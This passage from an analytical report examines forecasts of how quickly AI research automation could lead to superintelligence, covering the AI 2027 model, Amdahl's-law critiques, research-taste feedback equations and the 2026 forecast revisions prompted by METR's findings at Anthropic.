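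Assuming that the initial speed-up stays constant gives almost exactly the same percentages as the simulation. A constant speed-up would have to be at least 6 to fit three years of total progress into one, and at least 20 to fit in ten years. If it is drawn from 2 to 32, evenly on a logarithmic scale, it has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. In the simulation, progress speeds up after the start in some runs and slows down in others, but the two seem to roughly cancel out over the first year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the range of 2 to 32, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge "massive uncertainty" about the initial speed-up.

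Two people who agree about how fast AI research will go could still disagree threefold about the chance of reaching ASI within a year if they assume different ability rates. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, ASI is 9.2 OOMs above the starting AI, or about nine years of progress, so the chance is only around 20%. At 4 SDs per OOM, ASI is 2.75 OOMs away, and the chance is around 60%.

Davidson and Houlden tested two complications. The first is that each new generation of AI takes time to train, so a faster research process has to use some of its gains to shorten training runs. Including this changed the percentages by only a point or two. The second is that the speed-up might build gradually from today's level instead of arriving all at once. They again found that three years of progress in one year was likely, but ten was not. However, their main forecast holds chips constant, so it is too slow if companies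 keep building data centres.

### Counting the gap in years of human research

In the forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure each part of the gap by how long people would need to cross it on their own, rather than in OOMs. For example, they ask how many years a company that has just built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take to build a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), assuming its staff can't use the SAR for research, have the same chips as before, and are joined by nobody new.

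Their answer of 19 years comes from a short calculation:

1. People need about 10 years of research, counted at the 2025 level of effort, to build an AI that matches the company's median researcher.
2. They need about 5 more to reach SAR, which makes 15 in total.
3. Improvements get harder to find, so each equal step in ability, measured in logarithms, takes the same number of *doublings* of all the research done so far. Going from 10 years to 15 is log₂(15/10) = 0.58 doublings.
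4. By definition, SIAR is twice as far above SAR as SAR is above the median researcher, so it takes twice as many doublings.

years from SAR to SIAR = 15 × 2^(2 × log₂(15/10)) − 15 ≈ 19

The first term is the total research needed for SIAR, about 34 years' worth, and 15 of those years are already in the past.

If the second step takes 10 years instead of 5, research has to double to get from the median researcher to SAR, and then double twice more:

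20 × 2^(2 × log₂(20/10)) − 20 = 60

Raising one guessed input by five years adds 41 years to the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that input is 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 years to SIAR when the input is 1 year and about 390 when it is 25. Their published interval for the whole step is 2.3 to 380 years, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from this input.

The input is a judgement about why an AI that had mastered coding might still be a worse researcher than the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the missing skills might only need new training environments, which people could build in a couple of years. They guess about five years if those environments take much more compute or the problem needs a scientific advance. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

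They guess that going from SIAR to ASI takes one and a half more jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. This covers both outdoing the best people in the whole field, rather than in one company, and extending the AI's ability to every other kind of cognitive work. With the middle value of every input, the formula gives 80 years. Their published median is 95 because they draw the inputs from wide distributions. Changing the earlier guess from 5 years to 10 raises the formula's result from 80 years to 560.

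The 19-year estimate is reasonably consistent with the gap in OOMs. At Greenblatt's ability rate, SIAR is 5.2 OOMs above SAR, which software progress alone would cover in about 10 years at 0.5 OOMs a year. That pace depends on companies hiring more researchers and giving them more chips for experiments every year, so a company with fixed staff and chips would take longer. This also explains how the same gap can be about four years of ordinary progress and 19 years of progress with fixed staff and chips.

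### How 19 years become four months

Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate how much faster research would go with each AI's help. Their figure for SAR is 25 times. They first assume that all the company's researchers work 30 times as fast. Experiments don't run any faster, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Based on an informal poll, they estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would slow researchers at a leading company to 40% of their usual speed. They extend this to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiply this by 3 because there are 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best, then roughly halve it because copies of one AI share blind spots. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

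A separate survey about a similar scenario led to an estimate of 24. But a third method, which multiplied the gains from particular improvements such as smaller and better-designed experiments, gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it felt too high. They may well be right, but the results of their methods still differ by a factor of 16.

For SIAR, they raise the speed-up tenfold to 250, based on the survey about research taste, and for ASI they raise it to 2,000. The speed-up grows as the company crosses each part of the gap, so the time is shorter than dividing by the starting value would suggest. If it rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as people's *H* years of research get done, then

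calendar time = (*H* ÷ *a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

For SAR to SIAR this is (19 ÷ 25) × 0.39 = 0.30 years, and for SIAR to ASI it is (95 ÷ 250) × 0.42 = 0.16 years. Both agree with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation:

| Step | Human-only research | Speed-up, start to end | Median calendar time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 5.6 years |
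| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.01 to over 100 years |

(Kokotajlo and Lifland print the upper end of the first interval as 56 years. That is probably a misprint for 5.6, since 380 years of research would take about six years at these speed-ups, and their range of dates for SIAR ends in 2034.)

So 114 years of human research shrink to less than six months. The second step needs five times as much research as the first but takes less time, because the AI doing the work is much better by then.

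The medians are sensitive to the inputs. With 10 years instead of 5 for the step up to SAR, the formula gives 11 months to SIAR and another 11 to ASI, or nearly two years altogether. The intervals are wide, but they leave out uncertainty about the speed-ups, which Kokotajlo and Lifland kept fixed for lack of time. If SAR sped up research only 8 times, the low end of their range, and SIAR still multiplied that speed-up by ten, the 19 years would take 11 months. At the high end of 139 times, they would take under three weeks.

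Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 11.5 years of human research for the same step. That was fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, yet the forecasters expected the step to take a full year of calendar time. They evidently thought the gap was smaller but that AI would speed up research much less.

Davidson and Houlden very roughly convert the AI 2027 forecast into their own units. They put SIAR about six years of ordinary progress above their starting AI, and suppose that ASI is another four years above SIAR. The scenario's median path would then fit ten years of progress into 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than that.

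### A bet against Amdahl's law

AI research can speed up hundreds of times only if almost none of it still moves at human speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share *f* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most 1/*f*. If a tenth of AI research still moves at human speed, the limit is 10 times. For a speed-up of 250 times, at most 0.4% of the work can stay at human speed, or about ten minutes of a 40-hour week. For 2,000 times, the limit is just over one minute a week.

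Steve Newman's main criticism in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* rests on this point. Besides running experiments, people developing a model collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Each new field, such as law or medicine, may also need its own experts and methods. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. Newman says that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and he calls a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

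Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simple form of the objection. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, a task that takes half of researchers' time. If it picks experiments that are each worth ten ordinary ones, progress can go ten times as fast without anyone carrying them out more quickly, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit this AI to doubling the pace. Newman replied that AI research isn't just the product of two factors, and that good judgement about experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

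Greenblatt gave the stronger answer in the discussion below Newman's essay: each milestone is defined by the AI's *weakest* important skill. An AI isn't a SAR until it is at least as good as the best researchers at whatever would otherwise hold research up, and does those things 30 times as fast. One of AI 2027's authors agreed, and Newman accepted that the objection came mostly from misreading the milestones.

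This answer moves the difficulty to the period before SAR. If some research tasks are very hard to automate, SAR arrives later, but research can still speed up enormously once it does. Newman's doubts then apply to the time Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for getting from a superhuman coder to SAR, a few years, which Newman did think was too short.

The definitions also can't make experiments run faster. Greenblatt used pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing, as a contrast. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely speed up mathematics more than 1,000 times, however varied the work is. AI research needs chips, so its speed-up depends on how much more an AI could learn from the same chips. Greenblatt guesses that an AI company's best researcher uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. If that pattern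 continues, an AI twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would use compute 100 times as well as the best. Greenblatt found this extrapolation reasonable, but still thought that AI 2027's speed-ups were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

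Newman complained more broadly that the forecast strings together many guesses, each of which depends on the one before. The step from SIAR to ASI is the clearest case. Another reader asked why an AI that is superb at AI research would need only a little more improvement to be superb at everything. One author gave two reasons: the skills needed for long, varied projects should carry over to other work, and an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up whatever knowledge a new field requires. The author admitted that the forecast didn't justify this properly because they never got around to it. These reasons are plausible for law or chemistry, but less so for work that can only be learned by acting and waiting for the result.

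Newman also invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Greenblatt answered that delays affect people as well as AI, so they lengthen the human-only years but don't change the speed-ups. A century of research is already a generous allowance. An AI 2027 co-author added that their median date for human-level AI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 in three years. Adding extra time for the unexpected would have made the earlier forecast even worse.

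### A pace that is already changing

Lifland now considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said it is hard even to know how to ask about them. The AI Futures Project had already replaced the method in December 2025 with a model that simulates research step by step. In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years to get from an AI that can replace all of a company's human coders to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. The 2025 forecast's median was about one year from a similar starting point.

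Lifland also warned against estimating takeoff time by subtracting one median forecast date from another, which can make takeoff look more than twice as long as the forecaster expects. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything were about three years apart, but the median time between the two was only about 15 months. Both distributions have long tails of late dates, which push the medians apart.

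Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that actual AI progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

In November, METR published evidence of a sharper change after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and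 colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

If each OOM still adds as much to the score as it used to, effective compute at Anthropic is growing by about 2.3 OOMs a year rather than 1.2. At that pace, ASI's 8.3 OOMs would take three and a half years instead of seven, even if research never sped up again. Forecasters who measure takeoff in years of progress therefore have to say which years they mean. Greenblatt's five years of progress in one year meant 6 OOMs when ordinary progress was 1.2 OOMs a year, but five years at Anthropic's recent pace would be more than 11 OOMs, enough to reach ASI at 1.2 SDs per OOM.

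## When gains in research ability speed up the crossing

A higher ability rate shortens the distance to ASI, which is 2.5 OOMs above the best human at 4 SDs per OOM and 8.3 OOMs above at 1.2 SDs per OOM. It also speeds up the crossing. Once AI does the research, each OOM of effective compute produces better researchers, who find the next OOM sooner, and a higher rate makes that improvement larger.

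Gains in research ability speed up progress, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates both effects, and its equations show how high the ability rate must be for research to keep accelerating.

### How taste feeds back into software

The model's feedback runs through research taste:

1. Each OOM of effective compute adds a fixed number of SDs to the AI's taste, and each SD multiplies taste by the same factor.
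2. Research effort is taste × experiment throughput, where throughput is roughly how many experiments the company can run.
3. Effort improves software efficiency, *S*, according to d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*β*) × effort.
4. Better software means more effective compute, which improves taste again.

The parameter *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. As Lifland explained to AXRP, accumulated research must grow by *β* orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude gained in software efficiency. The median value is 0.315, so making software ten times as efficient takes about as much new research as the company has already done. The next tenfold gain takes about twice that.

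A second parameter, *m*, is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Its median is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8.

Coding also improves, but Lifland expects a very fast takeoff to come mostly from better taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run. Experiments need chips, and even instant coding would not give a company more chips or better judgement. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour speeds up research about 15 times in the model, though the forecasters are very unsure of this limit and give a 90% interval of 2 to 201. Taste has a limit too, but it is further off, and taste five times as good gets five times as much out of the same chips.

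### When each doubling comes sooner

Suppose the company's chips and experiment throughput stay fixed. Taste then grows as *S*^*m*, and the equation for software becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

If *m* is larger than *β*, research speeds up as software improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity because, with no limit on taste, the equation would reach infinity in finite time. If *m* is smaller than *β*, research slows down.

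Doubling taste takes 1/*m* doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of taste lasts *b* times as long as the one before:

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

The median values give 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the project's earlier AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

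Takeoff can be fast even if each doubling of taste takes longer than the last. The length of the takeoff depends as much on how long the first doubling takes as on whether later ones speed up or slow down. Going from the best human to ASI, 10 SDs higher, takes about six doublings. If the first takes a month, all six take about ten months when *b* is 1.2 (doublings slow down) and three months when *b* is 0.7 (doublings speed up). If the first takes a year, all six take about ten years and three years, respectively.

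The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues more informally that doublings might speed up. It reasons that tiny differences between human brains produce huge differences in research taste, which suggests that taste is far from any inherent limit. But the room above the best human only determines how long an acceleration could last. Whether doublings speed up at all depends on *m* and *β*, and each could take longer than the last even if taste has vast room to grow.

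Davidson and Houlden use a similar test, in which progress accelerates if *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of accumulated research, is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which makes acceleration about 60% likely. At the median, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. The equivalent ratio in the AI Futures Project's model, *m*/*β*, is 0.79. The two are measured slightly differently, since Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into a number of extra parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers much less natural than taste. Still, both medians are close to 1, where a modest change in either input switches progress between acceleration and slowdown.

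### A threshold of about 1.7 SDs per OOM

The ability rates from language models, games and brains can be converted into values of *m*. The conversion below is this report's own simple calculation from the model's inputs.

The model gives a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median 3.7 times the median's taste, a figure in line with a small survey of AI researchers. An ability rate of *s* SDs per OOM therefore gives

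*m* = *s* × log₁₀(3.7) ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.183 × *s*

Setting *m* equal to *β* gives a threshold of 0.315 ÷ 0.183, or about 1.7 SDs per OOM. Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 is below this threshold, while the rates of 4 from AlphaGo Zero's learning curve and 6 from human brain size are far above it.

The table shows the effect on takeoff time, assuming that AI starts level with the best human, software initially improves by 5 OOMs a year (ten times its ordinary pace), and the company gets no new chips. It also ignores limits on taste.

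| SDs per OOM | *m* | *b* | OOMs to ASI | Months at constant speed | Months with the taste feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (language models) | 0.22 | 1.35 | 8.3 | 20 | 57 |
| 1.35 (the model's median) | 0.25 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 18 | 33 |
| 1.7 (threshold) | 0.315 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 (AlphaGo Zero) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 6 (brain size) | 1.10 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 4 | 1.3 |

Choosing AlphaGo Zero over language models as the anchor makes takeoff about three times as fast at constant speed, and 25 times as fast when gains in research ability speed up progress.

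The size of the gap also matters much more below the threshold. If ASI were four median-to-top gaps above the best human instead of two, takeoff at the model's median would take about four times as long, because the later gaps are the slowest to cross. At 4 SDs per OOM, it would take only about 9% longer. People who expect a taste-only singularity can therefore misjudge the distance considerably and still estimate the duration fairly well, as long as taste doesn't hit a limit on the way.

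The second row can be used to check the conversion. The median *m* of 0.248 works out to 1.35 SDs per OOM. Lifland's "taste slope" was 2.1, but the August update left out the unit. The two figures agree if the slope is in SDs per year of progress and a year of progress is about 1.55 OOMs. That rate is close to the roughly 1.65 OOMs a year implied by the model's estimate that GPT-5, released 29 months after GPT-4, was about 4 OOMs ahead of it. The two figures can't both be right if the slope is in SDs per OOM or per doubling.

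On that reading, the slopes the forecasters chose in August fall on both sides of the threshold. If nothing else in the model changes, Lifland's 2.3 becomes about 1.5 SDs per OOM, Halstead's 2.69 becomes 1.7, and Kokotajlo's 3 becomes 1.9. The three work together and use the same model, but they disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate.

The threshold is uncertain. Replacing the 3.7 with Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figure for a whole company's speed, 6.25, lowers it to 1.2 SDs per OOM, right at the language model rate. Using their figure for experiment selection, 3.25, raises it to 1.9. The AI Futures Project also calls its estimate of how readily research turns into better software "fairly aggressive", and a more cautious estimate would raise both *β* and the threshold. The range that seems fair for language models, 0.5 to 2 SDs per OOM, includes the threshold,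 so their exam results can't rule out acceleration.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 also comes with more and faster copies of the AI. The taste feedback leaves these out, so it understates how much AI would help if the extra copies could do useful work besides writing code, instead of waiting for chips.

### What the simulations show

The forecasters ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. With Lifland's settings, each doubling of taste comes faster than the last in 38% of runs, and in 17% the speedup is at least as sharp as in the AI 2027 forecast.

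Takeoff is fast more often than the second figure suggests. The model gives a 38% chance that going from a superhuman coder to ASI takes no longer than AI 2027's median of about a year, so at least 21% of runs are that fast without such a sharp acceleration in taste. A brief investigation by the forecasters suggested that the main reason was growth in compute, since the AI 2027 forecast had held the supply of chips fixed.

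More chips add to effective compute directly, improve taste through larger training runs, and allow more experiments. Suppose training and experiment compute both grow fivefold in a year. With the model's median settings, the larger training runs improve taste about 1.5 times. Throughput rises by up to 2.8 times, since experiment compute has diminishing returns in the model. Research therefore goes about four times as fast, while each OOM of better software slows it by only 14%. Software would have to improve by more than 9 OOMs that year to cancel the speedup from new chips.

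Chip growth matters most for takeoffs that last a few years. In four months, a company growing at that rate gets only about 70% more chips, so a takeoff of a few months still has to come mainly from software. New chips also keep software progress from stalling in many of the model's runs. The project describes the new model as less "binary" than the old one for this reason, with fewer very fast takeoffs and fewer very slow ones. But the number of chips may not keep growing at today's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and research staff to slow.

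In the median run, getting from an automated coder (AI that can replace all of a company's human coders) to ASI takes about five years. Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland adjusted the model's results as follows:

| Automated coder to ASI | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These respond more slowly than software, but a year or more might be enough for them to matter. Companies with a huge supply of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer chips. Lifland thought the model's unknown mistakes probably made its predicted takeoff too fast, but that these other considerations outweighed them.

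Such adjustments are reasonable, but they make the published medians depend on judgement as much as on the equations. Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its date for the automated coder, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input.

The time from automated coder to ASI is very sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can also stretch it beyond six and a half years:

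- how many median-to-top gaps above a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) an AI needs before it matches top experts at virtually everything
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median's
- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how good the automated coder's taste is when it arrives

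The number of gaps is hard to estimate because the model simulates AI research, not fields such as law or medicine. In the model, AI gains general ability once its research taste is far enough above the best human's, a conversion the project calls "very rough".

METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from software engineering. If the two are one skill, measured on smaller and larger tasks, an AI that can replace every coder may already have most of the taste it needs, and the model's middle stage would be short.

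### Forecast revisions in 2026

The forecasters have since brought their dates forward three times. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the change to faster progress in agentic coding than expected. Both forecasters now thought that the length of coding tasks AI can manage was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

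| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a way to predict when the automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and leads to May 2028. The same update made the model account for the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, because short doubling times are only useful if training can keep up.

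The November revision was much larger. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had risen to 1.9 times its old level. If AI accounts for 80% of that rise, AI alone raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. In those runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027, and AI typically already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters all now expect SAR in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

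An earlier SAR also makes a fast takeoff more likely in the model. Among the December runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shrank faster than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all runs. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together. Kokotajlo has doubts about the connection, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips.

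Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the forecasters changed their forecasts too much, partly because METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not how hard it is to get from there to expert ability in every other field. People who expect long timelines often think this step depends on collecting data outside AI research. In the model's terms, METR's report is evidence about how soon SAR arrives, but not about how many gaps above SAR the AI then has to cover.

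Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain it, although 凤凰网 (Ifeng) says the public report omits the supporting evidence. Tadepalli notes that METR didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, and in Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

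Surveys of AI company staff disagree as well. In informal polls at Anthropic, researchers said AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier found a sevenfold speed-up would be enough to explain AI's contribution, but now considers even that implausible, because it would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use current frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this amounts to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

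This is a strong objection to the polls, because people probably exaggerate less when they have to name what they would give up. But the OpenAI question compares new AI with slightly older AI rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is too low for AI's total contribution. The true figure could be well above 1.1 and still below 1.7. In that case, the November forecast would rest on model runs that are too fast.

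Google DeepMind's experience is also hard to interpret. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. But at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

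The two statements could both be true. When ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could supply much of that extra effort without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution, though, and an executive has commercial reasons to emphasise it. Tadepalli draws the opposite lesson from the lab's recent success, arguing that, because Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public models without the acceleration that METR describes at Anthropic, help from AI may not yet decide who is ahead.
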